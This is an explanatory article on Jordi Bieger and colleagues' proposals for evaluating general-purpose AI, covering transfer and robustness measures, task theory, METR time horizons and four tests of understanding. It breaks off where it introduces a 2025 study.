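# Jordi Bieger on evaluating general-purpose AI

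## Why a system that keeps learning needs different tests

Jordi Bieger is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who has worked on teaching and evaluating general-purpose AI, which is designed to handle a wide range of tasks, including some its designers did not foresee. Bieger and his co-authors also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). His undated edX profile, *Jordi Bieger*, lists bachelor's and master's degrees in AI from Radboud University Nijmegen, doctoral research at Reykjavik University and a post at Delft University of Technology, where he worked on a platform for large online deliberations. He called the teaching half of his doctoral research "artificial pedagogy".

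In the 2016 workshop paper *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger and four co-authors argued that a system that keeps learning needs different tests from one whose behavior stays fixed. Bieger, Kristinn R. Thórisson and Thröstur Thorarensen worked at Reykjavik University's Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents. Jóna S. Sigurðardóttir worked at the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, which Thórisson directed, and Bas R. Steunebrink worked at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland.

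They wrote it for the first workshop on Evaluating General-Purpose AI (EGPAI), held on 30 August 2016 as part of the European Conference on AI in The Hague. Thórisson, but not Bieger, was among the four editors of the proceedings. The second workshop was held in Melbourne on 20 August 2017, alongside the International Joint Conference on AI. Its call for papers lists Bieger on the programme committee and five other people, including Thórisson, as organizers (EGPAI, 2017). Bieger first became an organizer in 2018, when the series merged with two others for a joint workshop in Stockholm, according to the committee list of AEGAP (2018).

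### What there is to observe

Suppose someone wants to know how good a robot is at cooking in people's homes. The robot is the system under test. Bieger and colleagues divide it into a body, here the arms and cameras, and a controller, which governs the body and includes everything that changes as the robot adapts. They call the task and its surroundings together a task-environment. The surroundings are the stove, the eggs, the people walking through, and the rules by which all of these behave. The task is a set of criteria for which arrangements of the kitchen are desirable and which end the job in success, such as an omelette on a plate, or failure, such as a fire.

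The robot's knowledge, K, is meant in a broad sense and includes everything that can change through learning, such as beliefs (the salt is in the left cupboard), skills (how to crack an egg) and priorities (gas off first, then the door). Whatever stays constant belongs to A, the system itself. The robot's performance on task X is P(X, A, K), a number between -1 and 1.

Black-box evaluation of a cooking robot uses only its inputs, outputs and their consequences, so it suits a fair comparison with a human cook. White-box evaluation also uses the robot's internals, which helps when someone needs to find out why it burned an omelette. A black-box evaluator can taste the food or watch the robot cook. Tasting is much easier, but it leaves out most of the evidence about how the robot made the food.

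In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) added a distinction between online evaluation, which requires running the system, and offline evaluation, which requires only a description of it. Most methods are black-box and online. An offline, white-box assessment can begin before anyone has built the system, and a teacher can use one on a learner known only from its design.

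### Who is asking

Bieger and colleagues give three reasons for evaluating a system that learns. The first is to find out whether it does a particular job well enough. This is fairly simple when evaluators know how much the situation will vary and the system has little adapting to do, and it remains useful for tracking progress in training. The second is to map strengths and weaknesses in abilities that many tasks share, such as remembering past events, reasoning by analogy, ignoring distractions or responding in time. The third is trust, which here means being able to predict what the system will do in situations that nobody had in mind when they tested it. The paper bases its argument about safety on this third reason.

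Different people therefore need to know different things about the same robot. Its developer wants to know what to fix, and can reset the machine, rerun one breakfast fifty times and read its memory. A teacher wants to know what the robot has learned so far and which teaching methods work on it. The buyer cares how it performs in one kitchen and usually can't reset anything. An adversary, such as a burglar who wants the robot to unlock the back door, looks for weaknesses to exploit and strengths to avoid. An average score over a hundred recipes might satisfy the buyer, but it would be almost useless to the burglar.

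Bieger and his co-authors also distinguish laboratory tests, where evaluators control both the system and its surroundings, from tests "in the wild", where they may control neither. Almost no one except the developer can use a measure that requires wiping a robot's memory between trials.

### The trouble with one score

According to the 2016 paper, most evaluation methods took one of two approaches. Some tested whether a system had reached a given level, usually that of a human, as in Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine try to pass for a person in a text conversation. Others scored the system on a battery of tasks at a single moment. Bieger and colleagues thought both approaches missed the central fact about general-purpose systems, which is that they must learn in order to cope with the unforeseen. Learning changes K, and P(X, A, K) depends on K, so a score holds only for the system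 as it was on the day of the test. Bieger and colleagues were surprised that research on adaptive systems had mostly ignored adaptation. They acknowledged exceptions, but said they would have expected those to be the majority.

Legg and Hutter (2007), who otherwise take a very different view of measurement, give an example in *Universal Intelligence* that shows how much the timing of a test can matter. One agent soon finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. A second agent explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, their totals are about 90 and 36. The second agent catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead after that, leading by 936 to 900 at cycle 1,000. An evaluator who stops at cycle 100 will measure the rewards correctly but rank the agents in the wrong order for any long job.

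Legg and Hutter point out that most standard intelligence tests for people are static. They measure what someone knows and can solve now, so a gifted learner with little schooling may do badly. In a dynamic test, the examiner sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt and watches how the person adjusts. These tests are expensive and leave more room for the examiner's bias, but Legg and Hutter thought that automating the examiner could remove both problems when testing machines.

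Bieger and colleagues accept that a test at a single point in time still works for a stable job. For other jobs, the result needs to come with a record of what the system had learned by the time of the test and how fast it was learning.

They go further and call the search for a single test, or even a standard battery, "futile". They reason that nobody agrees on which features an adaptive system should have or what it should be for, and that nobody could, because the possible applications are countless. This argument is not enough on its own, because a standard test can be useful even when people disagree about the concept it measures. Psychologists have argued for a century over what intelligence is, yet IQ tests are among their most reliable instruments and predict academic performance well, as Legg and Hutter point out.

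Bieger and his Reykjavik colleagues make a better argument in passing. Human test-takers resemble one another, so examiners can assume a great deal about them. Evaluators have no such common reference model for machines. Two systems may have different senses, different kinds of memory and different ways of being told what the task is, so a test battery that suits one may be meaningless for the other.

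Later in the paper, Bieger and colleagues narrow their claim. They allow that evaluators may be able to build a test battery for a certain question about a certain set of systems, much like a school exam, but they rule out a battery that measures everything for every system. They instead want a task theory, a general account of tasks that evaluators could use to construct tests for specific purposes.

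Bieger and Thórisson later added a separate argument that a test stops measuring generality once researchers treat it as the target, because they build systems specialized for it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The problem is worst for a fixed, well-known battery of tests, the kind a field would adopt as its standard.

### Putting every task on one scale

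Legg and Hutter had set out to produce the single measure that the Reykjavik group would later call out of reach. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they take "wide" literally: their measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward on offer never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights are impossible. Their solution gives simpler environments more weight:

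Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−C(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ an environment, and the sum runs over all environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. C(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. (Legg and Hutter write this as K, which is unrelated to K for knowledge.) Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description about a millionth. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low because it can do nothing outside chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that only keeps statistics on which actions led to reward scores higher.

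The criticism about single moments does not apply to this measure, because V adds up reward over the agent's whole interaction with an environment, so learning quickly raises the score. But a single score can hide information that matters. A fast learner that forgets and a slow learner that retains could get the same Υ, even though a teacher would want to treat them very differently. For the buyer of the cooking robot, the score would weight kitchens by program length rather than by how likely the robot is to encounter them.

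There is also no way to compute Υ, because no procedure can compute C exactly. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and describe their formula as a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence. No finite set of checks can establish randomness, but mathematicians keep the definition and work on better checks. That is a fair defense of a definition. It also means that the 2007 formula and the 2016 paper conflict less than they seem to, because Legg and Hutter were saying what intelligence is, while Bieger's group was asking how a particular evaluator might learn something about a particular machine.

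José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, accepts the aim of a single scale but rejects the weights. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) starts from an earlier kind of test in which the subject completes sequences, with the same number at each level of difficulty. A complex sequence problem has a complex solution, but in interactive tasks either can be complex without the other. He proposed weighting tasks by difficulty, measured by the complexity of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that solves the task acceptably.

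The two schemes can treat the same task in opposite ways. An intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does has a long description, so the 2007 formula gives it a tiny weight. On the difficulty scale it sits at the bottom, because doing nothing solves it. Go is the reverse case, since its rules fit on a page but good play takes many books to explain. Legg and Hutter had considered the intricate but effortless environment and kept their weights anyway. They wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations of the world, so they weighted environments by complexity, regardless of how easy it is to do well in them. The choice of weights therefore depends on what the scale is for, which somewhat supports Bieger's insistence on asking about purpose first.

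Bieger and Hernández-Orallo soon wrote a magazine report together, with seven others. *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the new platforms on which researchers were training and comparing agents, including a set of Atari games, a version of Minecraft and OpenAI's Universe, which had 1,000 environments. They called these platforms an "unstructured collection of tasks", with no clear criteria for what to include or how much each task should count. Performance on "all tasks" was meaningless, they wrote, without a probability distribution over those tasks. They described two ways to weight the tasks and mentioned a third, based on what humans and animals face every day, but chose none of them. Among the ways forward, they listed the Reykjavik task theory and statistical methods from psychological testing. They reported that the main outcome of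 the 2016 workshop had been a list of open problems, including how tasks relate to one another and what makes a task difficult.

### What evaluators mostly do

Neither side's approach has become standard practice. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, sorted more than 125 papers, most of them recent, into six approaches. Benchmarking accounted for 72 papers, or 57%. In benchmarking, evaluators typically give every system the same fixed tasks, compare the answers with an objective key and report an aggregate such as mean accuracy. This is close to what the 2016 paper criticized. The mix of items in the benchmark determines the weights, rather than a theory of complexity or difficulty.

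Less research serves the purposes that Bieger's group wanted to add. Work that infers underlying abilities from test results, which comes closest to mapping a system's strengths and weaknesses, made up 12% of the sample. Two other approaches aim mainly at assurance. Safety "evals", in which people often try to provoke harmful behavior, made up 10%, and methods from software verification made up about 8%. Burden and colleagues warn that their selection may over-represent benchmarking, so the 57% is a rough guide. They also left out research on the inner workings of AI systems, so the sample provides little evidence of how common white-box evaluation has become.

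They cite the 2016 paper as a "normative framework", a proposal for how evaluation should be done, and contrast it with their own description of how it is done. They coded each paper on eleven dimensions, from the type of task to the evaluator's discipline, but none records whether anyone tested a system before and after it had learned something, which is Bieger's main concern. Their "adaptive" category refers to tests that adjust to the system's earlier answers.

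## Measuring learning, transfer and robustness

An evaluator who lets K change can turn P(X, A, K), the score of system A with knowledge K on task X, into a measure of learning. Train the cooking robot on omelettes, test it every hour and plot the scores against the hours of training, and the plot is a learning curve. Bieger and colleagues write each point on it as

P(X, A, K(X, A, K0, t0:tn))

The inner expression stands for what A knows after training on X from time t0 to time tn, having started with knowledge K0. An evaluator can also fix the score and measure what it takes to reach it, such as the hours of training needed to score 0.9. Bieger and colleagues complain that researchers concentrate on accuracy and treat efficiency as secondary. They would let P combine accuracy with speed and energy use, and they would measure how much new knowledge a task requires as well as how many hours.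 These two measures can differ because many algorithms process the same data repeatedly.

A teacher would also like to predict how long the robot will take to learn a recipe it has never tried. Averaging its learning curves over similar tasks might give a general learning rate, but only if the scores share one scale and the evaluator corrects for each task's size and complexity. There is no agreed way to make that correction.

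### What one task does to another

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on doing or learning another. Suppose a robot with no cooking experience needs 100 hours of practice to score 0.9 on crêpes. An identical robot first practises omelettes for 40 hours. It then scores 0.95 on omelettes and 0.5 on crêpes, which it has never made. It needs 50 hours of crêpe practice to reach 0.9 on them, and by then its omelette score has dropped to 0.7. A third identical robot scores 0.75 on crêpes after practising only crêpes for 50 hours.

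| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transfer | Crêpe score after training only on omelettes | 0.5 |
| Loss | Omelette score minus crêpe score at that point (0.95 − 0.5) | 0.45 |
| Gain | Crêpe score after 50 hours on crêpes, with the omelette training minus without it (0.9 − 0.75) | 0.15 |
| Training-time transfer | Hours on crêpes to reach 0.9, from scratch minus after omelettes (100 − 50) | 50 hours saved |
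| Composite time | Hours on omelettes plus the remaining hours on crêpes (40 + 50) | 90 hours |
| Interference | Omelette score before the crêpe training minus after it (0.95 − 0.7) | 0.25 |

A teacher needs the composite time to decide whether to split a lesson into parts. In the example, teaching omelettes first is worthwhile because it takes 90 hours in total, less than the 100 needed to learn crêpes directly. Bieger and colleagues define this measure in two ways that don't match. Their wording adds the time spent on X to the training-time transfer, which is the number of hours saved on Y. Their formula adds the time spent on X to the time still needed on Y. Both give 90 here only because the hours saved and the hours remaining are both 50. If the robot had needed only 30 hours on crêpes after omelettes, the formula would give 70 and the wording 110. The formula is the sensible reading,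 because under the wording more transfer would increase the composite time.

"Loss" is the least informative measure in the table. It compares scores on two different tasks, so it rises whenever Y is hard, even if training on X did no harm. In the example, the loss is 0.45 despite a saving of 50 hours. Bieger and colleagues also propose counting the least knowledge a system must add to reach a given score on Y. That could work for a system that stores knowledge as a list of rules, but it is much less clear what to count in a neural network.

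They give no formula for interference, but suggest methods similar to those for transfer. They write that learning a second language ought to improve the first but often makes it worse, and that many machine-learning systems lose old tasks altogether when they learn new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic interference or forgetting, and Bieger had co-written a 2009 conference paper on preventing it. A household that wants both dishes at 0.9 can't stop training at hour 90, whatever the composite time.

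These comparisons need three identical robots, or one that the evaluator can reset. If the robot learns during a test, the test changes K, so an evaluator who tests every hour is partly measuring the effect of the tests.

### Distance from the training conditions

To measure robustness, the evaluator uses the same expression as for raw transfer, train on X and test on Y, but varies Y in steps and plots performance against its distance from X. Suppose two robots trained in good light cook at four light levels, each dimmer than the last. The first scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the second scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and −0.2. Both average 0.65. The first gets gradually worse, which Bieger and colleagues call graceful degradation. The second does better at the first three levels but fails suddenly at the fourth, so an owner who had tried only the first three would have preferred it.

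Evaluators can easily test robustness by dimming the light or by adding sensor noise, delays, irrelevant objects or a second task to do at the same time. They can also corrupt the system's memory or disable one of its components. Bieger and colleagues doubt that any system can work without ever breaking down, since nobody can foresee every situation. They would settle for one that notices trouble and then asks for help, retreats to a safer situation or gathers information so that it can adapt.

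A score alone won't show whether a system failed safely. Suppose a robot is making an omelette when smoke fills the kitchen, and it scores 0. Its controller may have crashed with the gas still on, or it may have turned off the gas and called its owner. An evaluator could subtract points for leaving the gas on, but such penalties only cover outcomes that someone thought of in advance. Rewarding every shutdown would be no better, because a robot that refused to cook at all would do well. Bieger and colleagues conclude that the evaluator may have to examine the system's behavior, motives and reasoning, which in practice means recording what it did alongside its performance curve.

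The horizontal axis is harder to define when it measures the distance between two kitchens rather than an amount of noise. Bieger and colleagues define this as the distance between two lists of measured properties, and they allow any standard way of calculating it. The choice of calculation can change which kitchen counts as farther away. Suppose one test kitchen differs from the training kitchen by 3 units of clutter and 3 of dimness, and another differs by 5 units of clutter alone. If the evaluator adds up the differences, the first kitchen is farther away, at 6 against 5. By straight-line distance it is nearer, at about 4.2 against 5. The same test results would then give two different curves. The evaluator also has to decide what a unit of clutter is.

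### Building tasks to order

The Reykjavik group had started on this problem a year earlier. In *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2015) asked for a framework that would let evaluators build and vary tasks easily, generate them automatically and analyze features such as complexity and similarity. They listed eleven properties that evaluators should be able to adjust, including randomness, how much the agent can observe, how far it can undo its mistakes and how many other agents are present.

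Their example is a 21-line description of a task in which an agent at position (4, 10) has to reach (3, 3). The agent earns 10 points on arrival and loses a point at every earlier step. Replacing one line makes the goal swing from side to side. Other small edits delay the agent's view of its own position or hide the goal at every second step. By 2015 the group had built mazes this way, as well as tasks with logic about as complex as that of Pac-Man and Pong.

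With such a language, an evaluator knows exactly how two tasks differ, but not how large the difference is. For example, the evaluator still doesn't know whether a moving goal is a bigger change than a delayed view. Thórisson and colleagues suggested drawing each task as a graph of its variables and comparing the graphs. One difficulty they saw is that a small change in the code can have a large effect on the task.

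A paper the following year set out what a full theory would need. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, compare AI with aeronautics. An engineer who raises the wind speed in a simulation knows what that change means for an airplane, while AI researchers pick their tasks case by case and can't say how one relates to another. A task theory, they write, should support six things:

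1. comparing tasks, whether similar or dissimilar;
2. moving between a concrete task and a more abstract version of it;
3. estimating the time, energy and other resources a task takes, including the cost of errors;
4. describing a task's complexity through measures such as how much the performer can observe and how late feedback arrives;
5. breaking a task into subtasks and basic elements;
6. constructing new tasks by combining or varying old ones, or from a specification.

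They expect a large benefit if evaluators can place any two tasks on the same dimensions. Evaluators could then compare two systems that had never taken the same test, and the field would not need a standard battery of tests.

### The driving example

Thórisson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car on a frictionless road. The car has a mass of 2 and starts at rest at position 2 with 10 joules of energy. The driver controls only the power, from 0 to 10, and observes only the position. The goal is to get beyond position 10 in less than 5 seconds with some energy left.

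By the equations of motion, a car at constant power p reaches a speed of √(pt) after t seconds and has covered a distance of two-thirds of that speed multiplied by t. In the first of the paper's two runs, the car uses full power and empties its tank after 1 second, at about position 4.1, then coasts the rest of the way and arrives after 2.863 seconds. In the second, at a power of 0.15, it arrives after 9.865 seconds with 8.52 joules left. Neither run meets the whole goal, since the first uses all the energy and the second is almost 5 seconds late.

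A constant power of 1.2 does meet it, in 4.93 seconds with about 4.1 joules to spare, and so does any constant power from about 1.16 to 2.63. Using full power for 0.3 seconds and then none is both faster and more efficient than a constant 1.2, as the car arrives after 4.72 seconds with 7 joules left. An evaluator can work this out before testing any drivers, and can then compare each driver with what is physically possible as well as with other drivers.

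For harder tasks, the group proposes measuring the share of all possible action sequences that solve the task, which is the chance that a random performer succeeds. When one task follows another, the shares multiply, as long as the way the first task ends doesn't affect the second. If random driving completes the first leg of a trip 1 time in 10 and the second leg 1 time in 20, it completes both 1 time in 200. The rule fails if the car can finish the first leg with an empty tank, and it fails for most real chores because each step changes the conditions for the next.

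The theory also deliberately leaves out the performer's mind and covers only the task, the surroundings and the body. This keeps the measurements physical, but difficulty also depends on the mind, as the group acknowledges in its workshop paper. The physical distance between two tasks may be a poor guide to how differently a particular learner will do on them.

### What the group built

Thröstur Thorarensen turned these ideas into software for his master's thesis. *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) describes an early Python version, in which evaluators assemble physical tasks from objects, motors, sensors and goals. The program can plot the least energy a task requires for each finishing time, then add a system's attempts to the same graph.

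They tested a learner that used SARSA, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Its first task was to drive a car to a target within 60 seconds on 5,000 joules, enough for 25 seconds at full power. The second task added a plotter that the learner had to switch on at the right spot and that locked the car in place while running. The learner practiced from starting points closer to the target, then had 200 attempts at each task and kept learning throughout. On the plotter task, a controller with hand-written rules performed much better and more consistently than the learner, but it never improved. The task was physically the same for both, so the gap came entirely from factors the theory leaves out.

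Another hand-written controller had to bring 10 objects to their targets, and then 20. The larger task took more time and energy, but less than twice as much, which Thorarensen and colleagues took as a sign that the controller scales well. They add that the result might partly reflect how they built the environment. Since this controller doesn't learn, the test measures how a fixed rule performs on a bigger task.

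None of these experiments produced the transfer measures. Composite time would have suited the learner's practice from easier starting points, but the paper reports no comparison with a learner that skipped this practice. Thorarensen and colleagues call the program's analysis functions very limited. The thesis abstract in Thorarensen's code repository, *task-env-model*, however, describes the approach as suitable for complex, state-of-the-art controllers. The only kind it names is SARSA, and its case for more intelligent systems comes from theoretical analysis. The repository contains 24 commits and no releases.

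Work on representing tasks continued at Reykjavik, where Belenchia's master's thesis represented the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart as a graph of variables, with the observable ones marked. This develops the 2015 idea of comparing tasks by their graphs, but only for a task with few variables, and the 2016 paper acknowledges that doing the dishes has a great many.

### Ordering tasks by human time

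The best-known scale for unlike tasks today comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It orders tasks by how long they take skilled people and doesn't use a theory of their structure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

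This looks much like a robustness curve, with human time as the distance. It is practical and puts a debugging job and a security exercise on the same axis. But tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time does not explain which tasks fell into which group, and this is the kind of thing a task theory would have to explain.

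The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are uncertain too. A pseudonymous forum writer, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

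In November 2026, METR extended the scale with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, with weaker results. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon measured on checkable tasks is thus a poor guide to open-ended work, even when both would take a person the same amount of time.

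Each point on METR's graph of rising horizons is a different model, so in Bieger's notation A changes from point to point, and the graph is not a learning curve. Each model's six runs at a task are independent, so they measure what the model can do with the knowledge it starts with, not whether doing one task would make it better or worse at the next.

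## Testing whether a system understands

A cooking robot may score 0.9 in every kitchen its evaluators have tried and still not understand why its methods work. Bieger and colleagues illustrated this gap with image recognition. By the early 2010s, neural networks could label photographs well, in some cases about as well as people. Experiments published between 2013 and 2015 showed that slight changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it, and that networks could confidently recognize objects in images that look like nonsense to people. The test scores were accurate for pictures like those in the training data, but they did not reveal these failures.

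Bieger and Thórisson (2017), in *Evaluating Understanding*, argue that a system can't systematically adapt its knowledge to new situations unless it understands what made that knowledge true in old ones. They don't claim every job requires this, since memorization works where nothing changes and correlations are often enough for prediction. For example, a robot might notice that the extractor fan is on whenever the kitchen is smoky, and use one to predict the other. But to clear the smoke, it needs to know which causes which, or it may turn off the fan.

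In *Do Machines Understand?*, Thórisson and Kremelberg (2017) reject two common arguments that would make tests of understanding pointless. The first is that a machine that can do a task must understand it. Thórisson and Kremelberg reply that someone can complete a task by blindly following instructions, as in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", where a person who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to handle Chinese text. The second is that once a machine can do a task, the task evidently never required understanding. People who argue this assume from the start that machines can't understand.

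### Parts and relations

The group's definition comes from *About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016). A phenomenon can be any process, event, object or state of affairs, and it consists of parts and relations. Inward relations connect the parts with one another, and outward relations connect them with the rest of the world. For an omelette, the way heat sets the egg is an inward relation, and the way a burning omelette triggers the smoke alarm is an outward one.

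A system understands a phenomenon to the extent that its internal models are complete (they cover the parts and relations) and accurate (they represent them correctly). A robot needs to model the inward relations to know much about how an omelette cooks, and the outward relations to expect the alarm. Understanding is thus a matter of degree, and Bieger and Thórisson don't expect any system to have a complete model of the outward relations of something complex, because there are too many. The definition is purely functional, and Thórisson and Kremelberg leave consciousness out of it.

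The models are inside the system, so a black-box evaluator has to infer their quality from what the system can do. Bieger and colleagues propose testing whether the system can predict the phenomenon, achieve goals that involve it, explain it and re-create it. They score each ability from 0 to 1.

### Four tests on one circuit

Bieger and Thórisson illustrate the tests with a full adder, a small electronic circuit that adds three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and outputs the sum as a two-digit binary number. The circuit consists of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Bieger and Thórisson added delays, so that a change in an input takes time to reach the output.

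To test prediction, the evaluator reveals the values of some variables at certain times and asks about others. A question can leave out a value (what will the output be?), a time (when will it become 1?) or a variable (which points in the circuit will be 1?). If the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, a system that understands the adder can work forward to a sum of 2. Working backward from effects to causes often leaves more than one possible answer. A sum of 3 means that all three inputs were 1, but a sum of 2 leaves three possibilities, since any one of the inputs could have been 0. Bieger and Thórisson therefore let the system give several answers, with a confidence for each. They also recommend testing small sections of the circuit separately, because a wrong sum doesn't show what the system has failed to understand.

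Without the delays, the adder would be a poor test. Its three inputs have only eight combinations, so a system could answer every question about the sum from a table with eight rows. With delays, the answer also depends on when each input changed. Over ten time steps, the inputs can have 2^30 (about a billion) different histories. A system that knows the gates and the delays needs only a few rules to cover them all.

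In the goal test, everything starts at 0. The system must get the output X to 1 before time 10 while keeping Q, another point in the circuit, at 0. It controls A and B but can only observe C. Bieger and Thórisson give the delays as symbols, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose a change in A or B takes 1 time unit to reach the last XOR gate, a change in C takes 3, and the gate's result takes another 2 to reach X. Suppose also that Q is 1 whenever A and B are both 1, like the first carry in a standard adder.

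To make X equal 1 at time 9, the system can reason backward. The XOR gate must produce a 1 at time 7, so exactly one of its two inputs must be 1. One input is C's value at time 4. The other is 1 if A and B differed at time 6. The system can therefore read C at time 4 and still have two time units to respond. If C was 0, it sets either A or B to 1. If C was 1, it should keep A and B equal by leaving both at 0, because setting both to 1 would turn on Q.

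Now suppose C takes only half a unit to reach the gate. The gate then uses C's value at time 6.5, but the system has to set A and B by time 6. An opponent who controlled C could block the system every time. Bieger and Thórisson point out that the task can become impossible in this way, in which case failing it is not evidence of poor understanding.

To explain something, the system must pick out the causes that matter. Suppose an AND gate's output has just become 1 because input B changed to 1, while input A was 1 all along. The output depends on both inputs, but the system should name B, because B's change triggered the output's change. A printout of everything the system knows about the circuit would fail the test, even if every line were correct. The explanation doesn't have to be in English, and it can be about gates or electronic components, depending on the question.

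If an image classifier identifies a dog partly by its ears, the evaluator can then ask why it classifies those parts as ears. The evaluator can also change the situation, for example by asking a system that knows how to play tennis how it would play in microgravity. The answers help show whether the system has a compact model of causes or a set of memorized statements.

The group regards re-creation as perhaps the strongest evidence of understanding, following the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he didn't understand what he couldn't create. It means producing a model that leaves no aspect of the phenomenon unexplained. If it meant making a physical copy, nobody could understand the solar system. In the circuit example, the system receives one AND gate and three NOT gates and has to build an OR gate. It can do this by reversing both inputs, feeding the results into the AND gate and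 reversing what comes out:

| A | B | NOT A | NOT B | (NOT A) AND (NOT B) | Final output, after the third NOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The final output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, as in an OR gate. Bieger and Thórisson note that a system might instead take the gates apart and build an ordinary OR gate from their electronic components. An evaluator who accepted only the expected wiring would wrongly fail that system. A system could also pass without understanding, because four gates can be wired in so few ways that a program could try them all and keep one that matches the table. A larger design task would make such a search much harder.

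### Measuring growth

Bieger and Thórisson consider a general-purpose system's ability to acquire understanding more important than its understanding of any particular phenomenon. They propose testing the system, letting it learn and testing it again. Suppose a system first scores 0.9 on prediction, 0.4 on goals, 0.2 on explanation and 0 on re-creation. After a week with the circuit, it scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, an improvement that a test of prediction alone would miss.

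Two measurements of understanding give a rate of growth but don't show what produced it. Bieger and Thórisson also want to know what information and experience the system needed, whether it needed a tutor, how much it had to understand beforehand, and whether understanding related phenomena helped, which is a question about transfer. The second test needs new questions of similar difficulty, or the system may just remember the answers. Bieger and Thórisson say this work would require a more general set of tests than the one they describe, and ideally a framework for constructing related and unrelated tasks.

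The group had already applied its criteria to AERA, a system it designed to build causal models from observation. AERA watched two people hold a TV-style interview for 20 hours, then took part in interviews with people. In more than 20 minutes of recorded conversation, it produced 73 utterances with four minor grammatical errors, and Thórisson and colleagues found no errors in its turn-taking or gestures. Its designers had given it no information about these skills in advance, so it must have learned them. But the results all come from after the observation period, so they don't show how quickly its understanding grew.

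Thórisson and colleagues say AERA clearly demonstrated prediction and goal achievement, but only partly demonstrated explanation and re-creation. Their evidence for explanation is that AERA's models directly represent causes and effects. They don't report asking AERA why something happened.

### When the tests mislead

Bieger and Thórisson accept that a system without understanding could pass some of the tests, but they think it unlikely to pass all four. They support this with no experiment or estimate. The argument is strongest if each test catches a different shortcut. For example, a system that relies on correlations may predict well but choose actions badly, and one that reaches a goal through a lucky trick may be unable to explain how. If a system without understanding had a 1 in 5 chance of passing each test, and the chances were independent, it would pass all four only 1 time in 625.

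But the chances may not be independent. A system that had memorized an electronics textbook could describe the adder, say which input mattered and build the OR gate, which is a standard exercise. If the same shortcut works on every test, the chance of passing all four is still 1 in 5. Evaluators therefore need phenomena and variations that the system has not encountered, and they need to know how much these differ from the ones it has. A task theory was supposed to provide that, but nobody has completed one.

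A system that understands can also fail the tests. It may have an accurate model of the circuit but be unable to reason backward, or it may be able to give only one answer when several are possible. It may also not be trying to do the test. Bieger and colleagues give the example of a child left alone with a multiple-choice test, who might tick the boxes in a pretty pattern.

Some systems cannot state a prediction. Bieger and colleagues suggest putting such a system in a situation where a correct prediction would lead it to act differently from an incorrect one. For example, a robot that expects a pan handle to be hot might reach for a cloth. The evaluator would also have to try a cold pan, in case the robot always uses a cloth. The alternative is white-box evaluation, which might reveal what the system expected.

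### Explaining a concept and using it

In 2017, Bieger and Thórisson wrote that virtually no AI system could summarize a phenomenon and trace it to its most important causes. Bieger and colleagues had suggested that measuring explanations might be the most important and difficult challenge in AI evaluation. If a system wasn't built to explain itself, the evaluator's only option seemed to be inspecting its internals. They recommended designing general-purpose systems with the ability to give explanations.

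Language models now produce fluent explanations of almost anything, but it is less clear what a good explanation proves. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that could explain a concept could also use it.

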